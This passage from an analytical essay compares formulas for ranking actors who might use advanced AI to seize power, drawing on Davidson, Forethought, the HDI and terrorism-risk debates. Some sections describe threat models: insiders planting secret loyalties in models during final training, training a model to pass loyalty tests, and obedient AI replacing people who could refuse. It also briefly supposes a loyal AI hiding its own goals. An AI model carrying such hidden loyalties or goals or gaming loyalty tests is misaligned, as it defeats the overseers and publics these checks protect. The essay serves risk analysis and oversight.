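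Adding routes in this way differs from the Cioffi-Revilla and Starr formula, which pools every way of meeting a condition before it multiplies. Pooling makes sense for one person, whose different means can all serve the same motive, but not across people. If an AI lab leader has means of 0.9 and no motive, and a politician has a motive of 0.9 and no means, pooling their factors gives 0.81 before opportunity is included, while multiplying within each person and then adding gives zero. The larger figure would be right only if the two were conspiring.

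Davidson was more worried about countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia. He said their leaders have already accomplished half or more of the steps towards an executive coup, in which a sitting head of state removes the remaining checks on their power. A completed step has a probability of 1, so it no longer lowers the product. If six steps each have a 70% chance, the chance of completing them all is about 12%, but it rises to about 34% once three are complete. A ranking therefore needs updating when an actor completes a step, even if nobody has learned anything new about its character.

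Long products are also easy to get wrong. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how someone who splits an event into many steps and slightly underestimates each one will get a tiny probability that looks well argued. Ten steps that really have an 80% chance each give 11%, while ten steps judged at 70% give 3%. People usually make this mistake because they forget to condition each step on the earlier ones. A plotter who has got through six steps is probably more capable and more determined than the average plotter, so the seventh is more likely than it first seemed. Combining many routes with "or" produces the opposite error. Ten independent routes at 2% each give 18%, but slightly generous estimates of 5% each give 40%. Davidson's estimate is less exposed to these errors than most, because he thought only two of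 its steps were really uncertain.

### What multiplying commits its user to

The most obvious commitment is the veto, by which a zero on any factor makes the whole product zero. In practice nobody can be certain that an actor will never try, which weakens the veto more than its critics tend to admit. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that A is harmless, with a motive of 0.01, and 10% sure that A is hiding an ambition that deserves 0.91. The average is 0.1, the score A has had all along. A scores that high only because the analyst might have misjudged it, and a more trusting analyst who wrote down 0.01 would make A look ten times safer. Under the product rule, raising a motive score from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the result, just as raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 does.

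Multiplying also means that cutting any factor by the same proportion has the same effect on the total. Cioffi-Revilla (2022), in *Nabladot Analysis of Hybrid Theories in International Relations*, treats international events as compound events, whose probability depends on how many conditions they need and how likely each condition is. To compare influences measured in different units, he calculates elasticities, the percentage change in a result for a 1% change in one input. In a plain product, every factor has an elasticity of one. Cutting A's means, motive or opportunity by a fifth lowers its total to 0.0216 in each case.

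That equality holds only for proportional cuts. Taking 0.05 off A's motive halves its total, while taking 0.05 off its means lowers the total by about 6%. It also applies only to whole factors, not to the separate ways of meeting them. In the table for B, reducing the chance of a disputed election by a fifth lowers B's opportunity by only a tenth, because a security crisis could still provide an opening. The formula doesn't include the cost of each cut, so whoever chooses the safeguards has to work out which is cheapest.

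Because the product is proportional to each factor, a bias that scales everyone's score on one factor equally does not change the order. Suppose the analyst has been too trusting and everyone's motive score should be twice as high. A's motive becomes 0.2 and B's 0.6, both products double, and B still leads. With a simple average, the same correction can change the order. Doubling the motives moves A from 0.433 to 0.467 and B from 0.400 to 0.500, so B overtakes A even though the analyst has learned nothing specific to either of them.

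People are most likely to resist what multiplying the factors implies about very large means. If the score for means is the probability that an actor has enough, it cannot rise above 1. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that "enough" may be little. He said that if 10% of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the coup could succeed. An actor who controlled all of the systems would score hardly any higher on means than one who controlled that 10%. A, already at 0.9 on means, could raise its overall score by at most 11% through further growth in its capabilities, unless that growth also changed its motive or its opportunity.

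## Letting one factor make up for another

People who distrust the veto usually add the scores instead of multiplying them. In a weighted sum, each factor has a weight, the weights total 1, and the overall score is

*a* × means + *b* × motive + *c* × opportunity.

The simple average that put A ahead of B is a weighted sum in which every weight is one third.

In a weighted sum, the weights set the rate at which one factor makes up for another, rather than how important each factor is. If means and motive have equal weights, an actor who loses 0.1 of motive and gains 0.1 of means keeps the same score, whether the motive fell from 0.9 to 0.8 or from 0.1 to 0. Under the product rule, the rate depends on where the actor starts. For small changes it equals means divided by motive, so A, with means of 0.9 and motive of 0.1, needs to gain nine times as much means as the motive it loses. The rate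 rises without limit as motive approaches zero, which is why no amount of means can make up for having no motive.

Adding the factors can also put B ahead if motive gets more weight. If means and opportunity split the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once motive has about 43% of the total.

Because a sum trades one factor for another at a constant rate, it can rank someone who will not stage a coup above someone who might. Imagine a third actor who controls every military AI system in the country but would never try to seize power and will never have an opening. It scores 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.333. A fourth actor scores 0.3 on all three factors and averages 0.300. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0 and 0.027, which reverses the ranking. Changing the weights in the sum doesn't fix the problem, because at least one of three weights that total 1 must be a third or more. A perfect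 score on that factor, with zeros on the others, still beats 0.3 on all three.

### Clues to danger, or steps towards it

Adding makes much more sense if the scores are noisy clues to how dangerous somebody is, rather than the chances that each step towards a coup will happen. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that an official is plotting, which is odds of 1 to 99. The official has arranged unusual private access to military AI, which the investigator believes is ten times as common among plotters as among everyone else. The official has also always obeyed court rulings, which is half as common among plotters, and has recently replaced several auditors, which is twice as common. If the clues are otherwise unrelated, the investigator should multiply the odds by 10, ½ and 2, which gives 10 to 99, or about a 9% chance.

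Taking logarithms turns those multiplications into additions, so adding up points for each clue can approximate the right calculation reasonably well. The reassuring clue halves the odds, but the alarming ones more than make up for it. Only a clue that no plotter could produce would bring the odds to zero.

Adding the factors also limits the damage from one bad guess. Suppose B's true motive score is 0.3, but an analyst who has met B and liked him writes down 0.02. B's product falls from 0.060 to 0.004, a fifteenth of what it should be, and he probably disappears from the list of people to watch. His average falls only from 0.400 to 0.307. This is a serious advantage because anyone making these estimates knows so little about other people's willingness to seize power.

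But the average protects B only by giving motive less influence, and it would do so even if the analyst were right about his motive. Averaging three thermometers cancels some of their errors because all three measure the same temperature. Means, motive and opportunity are different things, so an accurate measurement of B's computing power doesn't correct an error in measuring his intentions. The investigator's three clues were all evidence about whether the official was plotting, so they belong in the motive score, where they can offset one another before that score is multiplied by the other two.

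### Two schemes from computer security

The Risk Rating Methodology from OWASP, a software security foundation, helps people decide how urgently to fix a flaw in a program. Users rate eight factors from 0 to 9. Four describe the skill, motive, opportunity and size of the worst-case group of attackers. The other four describe the flaw, such as how easily attackers could discover it. The likelihood of an attack is the average of all eight ratings, and an average from 3 up to 6 counts as medium. In OWASP's worked example, the ratings are 5, 2, 7, 1, 3, 6, 9 and 2, which average 4.375, so the likelihood is medium.

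The second score, 2, is for motive. Lowering it to 1, the score for little or no reward, brings the average to 4.25, and raising it to 9, the highest score, brings it to 5.25. Every average in this range is rated medium, so nothing the tester could learn about the attackers' motive would change the rating.

That may be fine for a website. Thousands of strangers can reach it and some of them will probably want to attack, so it makes sense to focus on how bad the flaw is. Far fewer people could take over a government with AI, and a large part of the ranking's purpose is to assess whether any of them wants to.

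OWASP allows teams to replace the plain average with a weighted one, and recommends tuning the scores until the results match the ratings of a team of experts. Tuning makes the method agree with the experts, but it doesn't show that they are right. The weights are disputed even in software, where attacks are common. The methodology's page now opens with a notice that people have debated the weighting of attackers' skill for years, and that OWASP will not accept edits on that point. Skill is the closest of the eight factors to means.

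A study of heart implants comes closer to ranking actors because it scores each kind of attacker separately. *Risk Assessment of Cyber Attacks on Telemetry Enabled Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Ngamboé, Berthier and colleagues, 2019) considers cybercriminals, industrial spies, foreign intelligence agencies and terrorist groups. For each attack a group might carry out on the implants or the equipment around them, it scores the group from 1 to 4 on each of capacity, opportunity and motivation.

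They then added the three marks to get a total between 3 and 12, which they called the probability. For each attack they kept only the likeliest attacker's total. They multiplied only at the last step, by a mark from 1 to 4 for impact, so the final risk runs from 3 to 48. Because only the highest total counts, an attack that three groups might each attempt can get the same total as one that interests a single group.

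Ngamboé and colleagues criticised an earlier assessment for estimating likelihood from technical difficulty alone, because an attack that is simple to carry out may not interest anybody. But they added their marks for capacity, opportunity and motivation, which allows technical skill to make up for that lack of interest. They gave cybercriminals 4 for capacity, 1 for opportunity and 1 for motivation in an attack that would plant malware in the device doctors use to program implants, so that the device misled them. They gave intelligence agencies 2 on each factor for extracting patients' data from a monitor in the home. Both total 6. Multiplying would give 4 and 8, although multiplying marks that only express an order has its own problems. An attacker with the lowest mark on every factor would still total 3, a quarter of the maximum.

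### Ranking by means alone

Some schemes go further and leave motive out, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (Naeem, Masood and colleagues, 2009) describes this approach in air defence, where a commander has to decide which of several incoming aircraft to engage first. Capability-based models rank the aircraft only by how much damage each could do to the protected sites, based on features such as its type and weapons. Intent-based models use an aircraft's heading, speed and altitude to estimate whether it means to attack. Models that combine the two are called "opportunity" models, though the word means something different in this ranking.

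Naeem and colleagues' system adds weighted scores for both intent and capability, along with a term for how busy the defending weapons are. Operators can adjust the weights and test the effects in offline scenarios. Radar can show an aircraft turning towards a base, but there is no similar signal of a general's intentions. This makes ranking by capability alone more tempting for coups than for air raids, and harder to correct when it is wrong.

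A recent proposal for testing AI models leaves motive out for a better reason. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) recommends that developers specify which attackers they have in mind before they evaluate a model that anyone will be able to download. His six attributes are technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon, all of which describe what attackers have to work with.

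Assuming that someone will want to attack makes sense when a developer tests whether a model could help build a biological weapon. The developer wants to know what a determined attacker could do with the model, and can't recall it if such an attacker turns up later. The result is conditional on someone wanting to try. The same is true of Forethought's list of likely coup-stagers, which rests on means and opportunity.

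### When the Human Development Index stopped averaging

Economists have argued for decades over whether a high score on one measure should make up for a low score on another, because they often combine several measures into a single number, called a composite indicator. A 2008 handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre sets out ten steps for building one. The sixth is weighting and aggregation, and the seventh is checking how much the result depends on choices like these.

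The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, is the best-known case. It combines life expectancy, education and income, after converting each to a score between 0 and 1. Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi (2011), in *The HDI 2010*, credit its popularity to its simplicity. For twenty years, the index was the plain average of the three scores. In 2010 UNDP switched to their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. Anand (2018) sets the two formulas side by side in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, writing *I*<sub>LE</sub>, *I*<sub>S</sub> and *I*<sub>Y</sub> for the scores for life expectancy, schooling and income:

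old index = (*I*<sub>LE</sub> + *I*<sub>S</sub> + *I*<sub>Y</sub>) / 3

new index = *I*<sub>LE</sub><sup>1/3</sup> × *I*<sub>S</sub><sup>1/3</sup> × *I*<sub>Y</sub><sup>1/3</sup>

A country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on the three dimensions of the Human Development Index used to tie with one that scores 0.7 on all three. Under the new formula, a geometric mean, the first gets 0.62 and the second still gets 0.70. According to *New HDI 2010*, a question-and-answer sheet, the purpose of the change was to stop high achievement in one dimension from making up for low achievement in another at a constant rate. UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) show that the index is still a geometric mean.

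Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the switch in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He asked readers to imagine a country just after a health crisis, such as an HIV epidemic. Such a country should surely put more emphasis on health than before, but an average gives an extra year of life the same value however short lives have become.

Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's director of development research, objected to what the new formula implied elsewhere. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income per person would offset a one-year fall in life expectancy, leaving the index unchanged. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, it was 51 cents, so a policy that raised incomes there by 52 cents a year and shortened the average life by a year would count as progress in human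 development. In the richest countries it was about $9,000. The highest figure was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. The switch to the new formula lowered the implied value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries.

The arithmetic is the same as for A. When scores are multiplied, a small gain in a factor near zero raises the product by a large proportion. Zimbabwe's income score was very close to zero, so a tiny gain in income could make up for a large loss of life expectancy.

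Ravallion had first raised the problem in 2010, and Rodríguez replied that the index was never meant to say what people should be willing to pay for a longer life. He said it measures capabilities, the conditions people have for building a life they value. Income adds a great deal to those conditions in a very poor country and almost nothing in a very rich one, so he expected a huge gap between the two. He also pointed out that Ravallion had given no ethical argument for a different principle. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this hard to reconcile with the case for the switch, because Rodríguez claimed that the trade-offs were irrelevant but had criticised the old index for having constant trade-offs.

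Ravallion had the stronger argument in that exchange, because anyone who changes a formula to change its trade-offs is responsible for the new ones. His later article, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), proposes another index that still allows only imperfect substitution, rather than a return to the old average. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that although the kind of index Ravallion preferred has more sensible trade-offs than the UNDP's, it produces less sensible rankings of countries.

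The switch barely changed the order of countries. The rankings under the two formulas had a correlation of 0.999, where 1 means an identical order, and Rodríguez calculated that Africa's index fell only from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world figure. Countries that do well on health tend to do well on schooling and income too, and when the three scores are similar, both formulas give about the same result. The choice of formula matters much more for ranking power-seekers if those with the greatest means often have weak motive because screening selected them for it.

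Multiplying can produce equally strange trade-offs there. Suppose an actor's means rise from 0.5 to 0.9 because it gains sole access to a much stronger AI system. A fall in its motive score from 0.1 to 0.056 would cancel the effect on its overall score, and an analyst might make that revision after one reassuring conversation. This trade-off is correct if means, motive and opportunity are probabilities of steps that a coup requires, because the chain rule of probability then fixes the exchange rate between them. UNDP could not defend its index this way. A country's level of development isn't the probability of anything, so no outside fact could settle the right exchange rate. If the three scores are only rough ratings of danger, Ravallion's objection applies in full.

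### One formula with a dial

The average and the geometric mean are two members of a family called power means. For three scores *x*, *y* and *z*, the power mean with exponent *p* is

[(*x*<sup>*p*</sup> + *y*<sup>*p*</sup> + *z*<sup>*p*</sup>) / 3]<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* gets closer to zero the result approaches the geometric mean. That is the cube root of the product, so it ranks actors in the same order as the product does. Lowering *p* gives more influence to an actor's weakest score, and raising it gives more to the strongest.

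| Exponent | Usual name | Actor A | Actor B | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards minus infinity | Minimum | 0.100 | 0.300 | B |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.208 | 0.383 | B |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.300 | 0.391 | B |
| 0.5 | | 0.365 | 0.396 | B |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.433 | 0.400 | A |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 0.551 | 0.408 | A |
| Towards infinity | Maximum | 0.900 | 0.500 | A |

B's three scores are close together, so its result changes little in the middle rows. A's result climbs steeply because A has one very high score and one very low one.

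B ranks higher when *p* is below about 0.74, and A ranks higher when it is above. Each actor has one factor at 0.3 (opportunity for A, motive for B), so those terms cancel and the ranking depends on whether 0.9<sup>*p*</sup> + 0.1<sup>*p*</sup> is larger than 0.5<sup>*p*</sup> + 0.4<sup>*p*</sup>. B's sum is slightly larger at *p* = 0.73 and A's is slightly larger at 0.74, where both actors have a power mean of about 0.398.

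The exponent also determines how much extra means would make up for a small loss of motive, which is (means ÷ motive)<sup>1−*p*</sup> times that loss. For A this multiple is 1 under the average, 3 when *p* is 0.5, 9 under the geometric mean and 81 under the harmonic mean. Anyone who wants partial compensation could first decide what the multiple should be at A's scores, then work out the exponent from it. A leads only if the multiple is less than about 1.8, its value at the crossover.

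It is hard to justify choosing an exponent of 1.5 over 2. The exponent at which the ranking flips also depends on the actors' scores. If A's motive were 0.15 instead of 0.1, A would take the lead at an exponent just above 0.5. Saying that the factors compensate "to some extent" therefore doesn't settle which actor is more worrying.

The veto, by which a zero on any factor makes the whole score zero, holds only when the exponent *p* is zero or below. For a deliberate seizure, an exponent between 0.74 and 0.91 is a compromise that avoids the absurd result in some comparisons but not in others. In that range, A beats B, and the actor with scores of 1, 0 and 0 ranks below the one with 0.3 on everything. But with an exponent of 0.8, A would score 0.35 even if its motive were exactly zero, so a person certain never to try would still rank above the actor with 0.3 on everything.

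The rules at the two ends of the table ignore most of the information. The minimum counts only an actor's lowest score. It gives A 0.1 and B 0.3, and A's means could fall from 0.9 to 0.2 without changing A's place in the ranking. If the scores are probabilities and nobody knows how the factors are related, the minimum is the highest an actor's total could be, so a cautious analyst could report it as an upper limit.

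Taking the maximum lets the strongest factor completely replace the others. That would be fair if any one factor were enough, which is not true of coups. The maximum makes more sense for combining scores within a factor. If an actor could take power either with military robots or by cutting off the country's computing, and would use only the better of the two, its means score should be the higher one. The maximum also makes sense for choosing the most likely attacker, as in the heart-implant study, if an analyst only needs to know about the worst case.

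### Screening first, adding afterwards

An analyst can also keep some of the benefits of adding by requiring a minimum score on each factor first. For example, the analyst might drop every actor with means below 0.3, motive below 0.05 or opportunity below 0.1, and rank the rest by their averages. This rules out the actor with scores of 1, 0 and 0. A and B both pass, and A leads as before. If the minimum for motive were 0.15, A would drop off the list.

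Naeem and colleagues make a similar division for air defence. Some parameters give an initial threat score that triggers the evaluation, and others rank the threats from most to least dangerous. This saves effort when most of the many objects on the radar are harmless.

Above the minimum, means still makes up for motive at a constant rate, so a great deal of means can make up for a motive that only just passed. If the minimum is 0.15, an actor with a motive of 0.149 is excluded, while one with 0.151 may rank first. A single mistaken estimate can therefore exclude an actor again, which is the weakness that adding was supposed to fix. If A's motive is really 0.2 and analysts' estimates vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 31% of them will fall below 0.15. A minimum of 0.05 would reduce that to about 7%, but it would exclude hardly anyone.

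A strict minimum is safer for means than for motive, because means are easier to check. But someone who knows the minimum may split computing power among several companies to keep each one below it, so the screen has to count everything under one person's control.

For motive, the analyst can compare the minimum with the top of a range instead of with a single estimate. If the evidence puts A's motive between 0.05 and 0.25, a minimum of 0.15 doesn't remove A, because the true figure could be above 0.15. A would leave the list only when evidence brought the top of the range below 0.15, so the analyst would never stop watching a powerful actor just for lack of information.

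## Whether great means can create motive or opportunity

A minimum score for motive makes sense only if an actor's motive stays roughly where the analyst found it. People who favour compensation can argue that great means change both motive and opportunity, which is a better argument than any for adding the scores. Control of the strongest AI might make A want to rule, or might remove the people who would have stopped it. An analyst could then multiply the scores and still find that means count for far more than one factor in three.

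B's total of 0.060 is about 2.2 times A's 0.027, so the effect would have to be large to put A ahead. The table shows the scores at which A would match B.

| What changes for A | Present score | Score that matches B |
|---|---|---|
| Motive alone | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Opportunity alone | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Both, in the same proportion | 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.15 and 0.45 |
| Means alone | 0.90 | 2.00, which is impossible for a probability |

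These figures favor A because they hold B's scores fixed. B has some means too, so any effect that means have on A's motive and opportunity may also apply to B.

### Replacing the people who could refuse

Anyone whose help a ruler needs can refuse it. Forethought points to soldiers who would not join coups, to whistleblowers inside companies, and to the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when two senior US justice officials resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating the president.

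On AXRP, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a minority can win a coup even if most soldiers would have preferred the old government. Soldiers do not want to fight one another or end up on the losing side, so each watches what the others seem to be doing. The plotters therefore try to make the coup look finished. They capture a radio station and announce that the generals are with them, or they gather the senior commanders, declare that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. This is a gamble on what other people will believe, and a commander whose forces were obedient robots would have much less need to take it.

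The record of arms manufacturers suggests that great means have rarely created an opportunity without this kind of obedience. Rich American companies have helped to arrange coups in poor countries, but rarely, and Davidson knew of no case in which a weapons company had used its own products to seize power. He explained that soldiers have to operate the weapons, and that an army buys from several companies, which would all have to collude. Advanced AI could weaken both obstacles, because autonomous weapons do not need soldiers and one AI company might design most of them.

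Suppose A's 0.3 for opportunity is a 0.5 chance that nobody whose help it needs refuses, multiplied by a 0.6 chance that nobody outside stops it. If A replaces all of those helpers with AI, the 0.5 becomes 1, which raises its opportunity to 0.6 and its total to 0.054, still slightly below B's. But helpers are also the people who warn outsiders. Forethought notes that AI could let someone build weapons without any workers who might report it. If losing those warnings raises the chance that nobody outside stops A from 0.6 to 0.7, A's total becomes 0.063, above B's.

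Whether outsiders would still stop A depends on secrecy, detection and rival AI systems, and Davidson thought all three could cause trouble for a company. An executive who planted a secret loyalty in a model would have to worry about records of the training data, employees with good analysis tools, and stored copies of the model that someone might examine five years later with a better test. The executive might not know until late whether the plan could work. A plotter whose company supplied half the army's AI also could not be sure of winning if a competitor supplied the other half. Opportunity therefore comes from a lead over everyone else, and a company could have enormous computing power without that lead.

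Davidson thought a president would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get exclusive access to the best systems, which an AI company has by default. But a president can openly demand loyal military AI by arguing that weapons should obey the commander-in-chief. Opponents with equally good AI could use it to analyse the danger and recommend responses, but they could not install their own software on government-controlled robots.

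Automation could therefore do as much for B as for A if B is a political executive. Suppose B's 0.4 for opportunity is a 0.5 chance that no helper refuses multiplied by a 0.8 chance that no outsider intervenes. If B replaces only some of its helpers, raising the 0.5 to 0.75, its opportunity rises to 0.6 and its total to 0.090. A reaches only 0.063, well below that, by replacing all of its own helpers.

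### Openings and ambition

Means or opportunity could also create motive. Forethought suggests that leaders might contemplate seizing power only if they have a clear opportunity, and gives this as a reason to put safeguards in place early. It adds that the most plausible scenarios begin with someone who wants much less power than they end up with. It makes no claim about how many people would try to seize power.

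Forethought's fictional scenarios show how the wish to seize power might grow. In one, the head of a government AI project fears that defence officials will turn his technology into weapons, so he makes every new system secretly loyal to himself. He sends robots to surround the White House only later, when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. In another, a company chief orders an army of small drones after the government tries to break up his monopoly. Both men begin by protecting something they already have, and they have more to protect as their power grows.

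There is also a simpler mechanism, which is calculation. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt would succeed, *G* what ruling is worth to the actor, and *L* what failure would cost. For someone who cares only about the odds, an attempt is worthwhile if

*s* × *G* > (1 − *s*) × *L*.

A's means and opportunity give an *s* of 0.27, so A would try only if it wanted to rule at least 2.7 times as much as it dreaded failure. If *s* rose to 0.6, A would try as long as it dreaded failure less than 1.5 times as much as it wanted to rule, and far more people would meet that condition.

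But some people would refuse at any odds, because they think seizing power is wrong. If there is a 70% chance that A is one of them, A's motive cannot exceed 0.3, however good the opening. Forethought itself notes that George Washington and most of the presidents after him chose not to seek a third term, and that US senators have kept the filibuster, a delaying rule that a simple majority could abolish. These cases are weak evidence about coups, since a third term was legal at the time and much less drastic than a coup, but they show that powerful people sometimes leave an opening unused.

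Greater means might weaken motive. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan argued that an executive who made an AI secretly loyal would have reason to fear that it was hiding goals of its own. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have tests that the AI could not cheat. But he accepted that a plotter would probably have to push the AI into the military faster than rivals could supply theirs, and that a company worried about misalignment would hesitate to do so.

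Psychologists have tested whether power changes the people who hold it. In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), David Kipnis had undergraduates manage workers in a simulated business. Some could raise or cut pay, transfer workers and dismiss them, while others had to rely on persuasion. The students with these powers tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of the workers' performance, credited themselves for the workers' efforts and preferred to keep their distance.

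Samuel Bendahan and colleagues came closer to measuring abuse in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). Participants divided money between themselves and their followers, and could take more at the group's expense. Among 478 people, leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice took more. In a second study of 240 people, the more honest leaders took less at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, is more hopeful. It found that power went with greater self-interest only in people who did not see being moral as central to who they were.

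Kipnis and Bendahan's group each gave power to some participants and withheld it from others, so they could separate the effect of power from the character of people who seek it. But taking extra money in a game is very different from overthrowing a government, and some findings in this field have not replicated. In *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing*, Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated an earlier experiment in which expansive postures had increased risk-taking, this time with 200 people. The postures made people feel more powerful but did not change the risks they took. The experiments support raising A's motive a little, but they cannot show whether it should be 0.12, which would leave A behind B, or 0.23, which would put A ahead.

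The same correction has to apply to B. If holding power adds an equal amount to both motives, it would have to add about 0.47 before A caught up in the ranking, raising A's motive to 0.57 and B's to 0.77. A smaller effect would put A ahead only if it raised A's motive more than B's, perhaps because A has more power.

### Systems that end up in other hands

Forethought expects that heads of state and military leaders may be able to demand access to a company's most advanced systems on national security grounds, and that employees would struggle to prevent this.

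The risk that someone else takes over A's systems lowers A's total, so it is not a reason to rank A high despite its low motive. Suppose B is a head of state with a 20% chance of taking over A's systems, which would raise B's means to 0.9 and leave A with nothing. B's means become 0.58 on average, and its total becomes 0.070. A's total falls to 0.0216, because A keeps its systems only 80% of the time. B's total rises from 2.2 times A's to 3.2 times.

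The danger from the systems themselves does go up. The probability that A uses them to seize power is 0.0216. The probability that B takes them over and then succeeds is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4, which is also 0.0216. The sum, 0.043, is 60% higher than A's original score. A legislature deciding how well to guard the data centre should use the sum. An investigator deciding whom to watch should use the separate scores, which put B even further ahead.

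An insider could also misuse the systems without owning them. On AXRP, Davidson thought the best-placed employees would be those who carry out the last stages of training, which shape a model's goals and personality. They might plant a secret loyalty in an unreported step. If they could read the code used to test for secret loyalties, they could train the model to pass and would not need the testers' help. Forethought also thinks major foreign adversaries will probably have a few insiders in each other's leading AI projects, and that these people could accomplish a lot with the support of a state's hackers and researchers.

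With enough insiders, the chance that at least one is willing can exceed the chief executive's motive. If 20 employees could alter the training and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is 18%. But an engineer who alters the training would find it much harder than a chief executive to go on to seize power. If their means are 0.3 and their opportunity is 0.1, the 20 together add only about 0.005 to the danger. Their willingness matters most when a foreign state supplies the means they lack.

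### Posts that change holders

Sometimes the person in charge of the AI systems is replaced but the systems stay. Suppose an office has three successive holders, each with an independent 0.1 chance of being willing to seize power. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. This comes close to great means making up for a weak motive, because each new holder inherits the office's means.

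The same calculation for B gives 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66. Multiplying by the means and opportunity of each office gives 0.073 for A and 0.131 for B, so B's lead narrows from 2.2 times to 1.8 times. A gains proportionally more from turnover because its motive started lower, but it overtakes B only with the thirteenth holder.

This assumes that any opening lasts throughout the period, as a badly drafted law might. If each holder needs a separate opening, such as a crisis during their own term, B's lead narrows only to about 2.0 times.

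Unequal turnover has a much larger effect. If A's office changes hands twice while B's holder stays, A leads by 0.073 to 0.060. If instead A is a founder whom nobody can dismiss and B's post has three holders, B leads by almost five to one. Turnover may well favour B, because elections and term limits regularly replace political executives, while some founders control their companies for decades.

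A post that becomes more powerful could also attract more ambitious candidates, so motive may rise from one holder to the next. If the motives of A's three holders were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the chance that at least one was willing would be 0.50, and A's total would be 0.134, just ahead of B's. A board that screened its candidates carefully could produce the opposite trend.

### The dispute over the terrorism formula

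American risk analysts have argued for years over the formula that FAS uses, threat times vulnerability times consequence. The Department of Homeland Security applied it to terrorism, defining threat as the probability of an attack and vulnerability as the probability that the attack succeeds. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argues that the product fails to adjust for correlations among its terms, that its numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that the scores cannot show how best to divide a budget for defence. Attackers also adapt, so a fixed probability for what they will do can be badly wrong.

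A link between motive and opportunity can reverse a ranking, just as one between means and motive can. Suppose A could act only during a national emergency, which has a 0.3 chance of happening. A's motive is 0.25 in an emergency, when it might believe that the country needs saving, and about 0.036 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1. But only its motive in an emergency affects the total, which is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.0675, instead of 0.027. If B's factors are unrelated, A is now more dangerous than B.

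The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted much of this criticism. Its expert committee found threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable way to break risk into parts, but concluded that multiplying them was not an adequate way to calculate the risk of terrorism. The committee granted that analysts could in principle account for dependence between the factors by estimating conditional probabilities and multiplying those. Such a product could not as easily represent feedback, where a choice that affects one factor changes the others.

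The committee was much happier with the formula for natural hazards. Forecasters of floods on the Thames had used something like it in the nineteenth century. Terrorists, unlike rivers, look for the weakest defence. The National Research Council warned that analysts who ignore this can overstate the value of a defence if attackers simply switch to another target, or understate it if the defence would deter them.

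*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success reaches a level he has chosen. The same reasoning applies to coups. Suppose that each year the chance of a successful coup is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A plotter who waits for at least 0.9 will act in one year out of ten, on average, and succeed 95% of the time. A plotter who settles for 0.5 will act in one year out of two, on average, and succeed 75% of the time. An analyst who used the average chance, 0.5, would underestimate both success rates. The patient plotter's overall chance of success is about 33% in a four-year term and 62% over ten years, so a secure position greatly helps a plotter who can wait.

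A plotter may also know things that the analyst does not. In another of their examples, an attack on one port has a 30% chance of succeeding and an attack on a second port has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if nobody had prepared. The defender can cut the deaths at one port to 100,000, or at both ports to 200,000. If the attacker knows only these odds, protecting the second port looks best, since the attacker would choose it. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether the second attack would work, and switches to the first port if it would not, protecting both ports saves 576,000 lives on average, while protecting only the second saves 540,000. An actor with exclusive access to a superb AI strategist would have this kind of advantage over the analyst.

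Ezell and colleagues, whose article Brown and Cox were answering, had defended the formula by arguing that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst knows, whether the subject is a terrorist or an earthquake. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have. Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can always write down conditional probabilities and multiply them, but that does not make the result a good guide to what an adversary will do.

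The ranking is an even worse guide if the adversary can see it. An oversight body that concentrated on B because of its higher score might cut B's opportunity from 0.4 to 0.15. B's total would then fall to 0.0225, putting A in the lead with 0.027. A might also notice that fewer people were watching it. The National Research Council recommended models in which the probability of a threat changes as the adversary responds, including models from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Cox proposed that the defender work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. The council acknowledged that fully game-theoretic methods were not yet ready for problems of realistic complexity.

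### What dependence concedes

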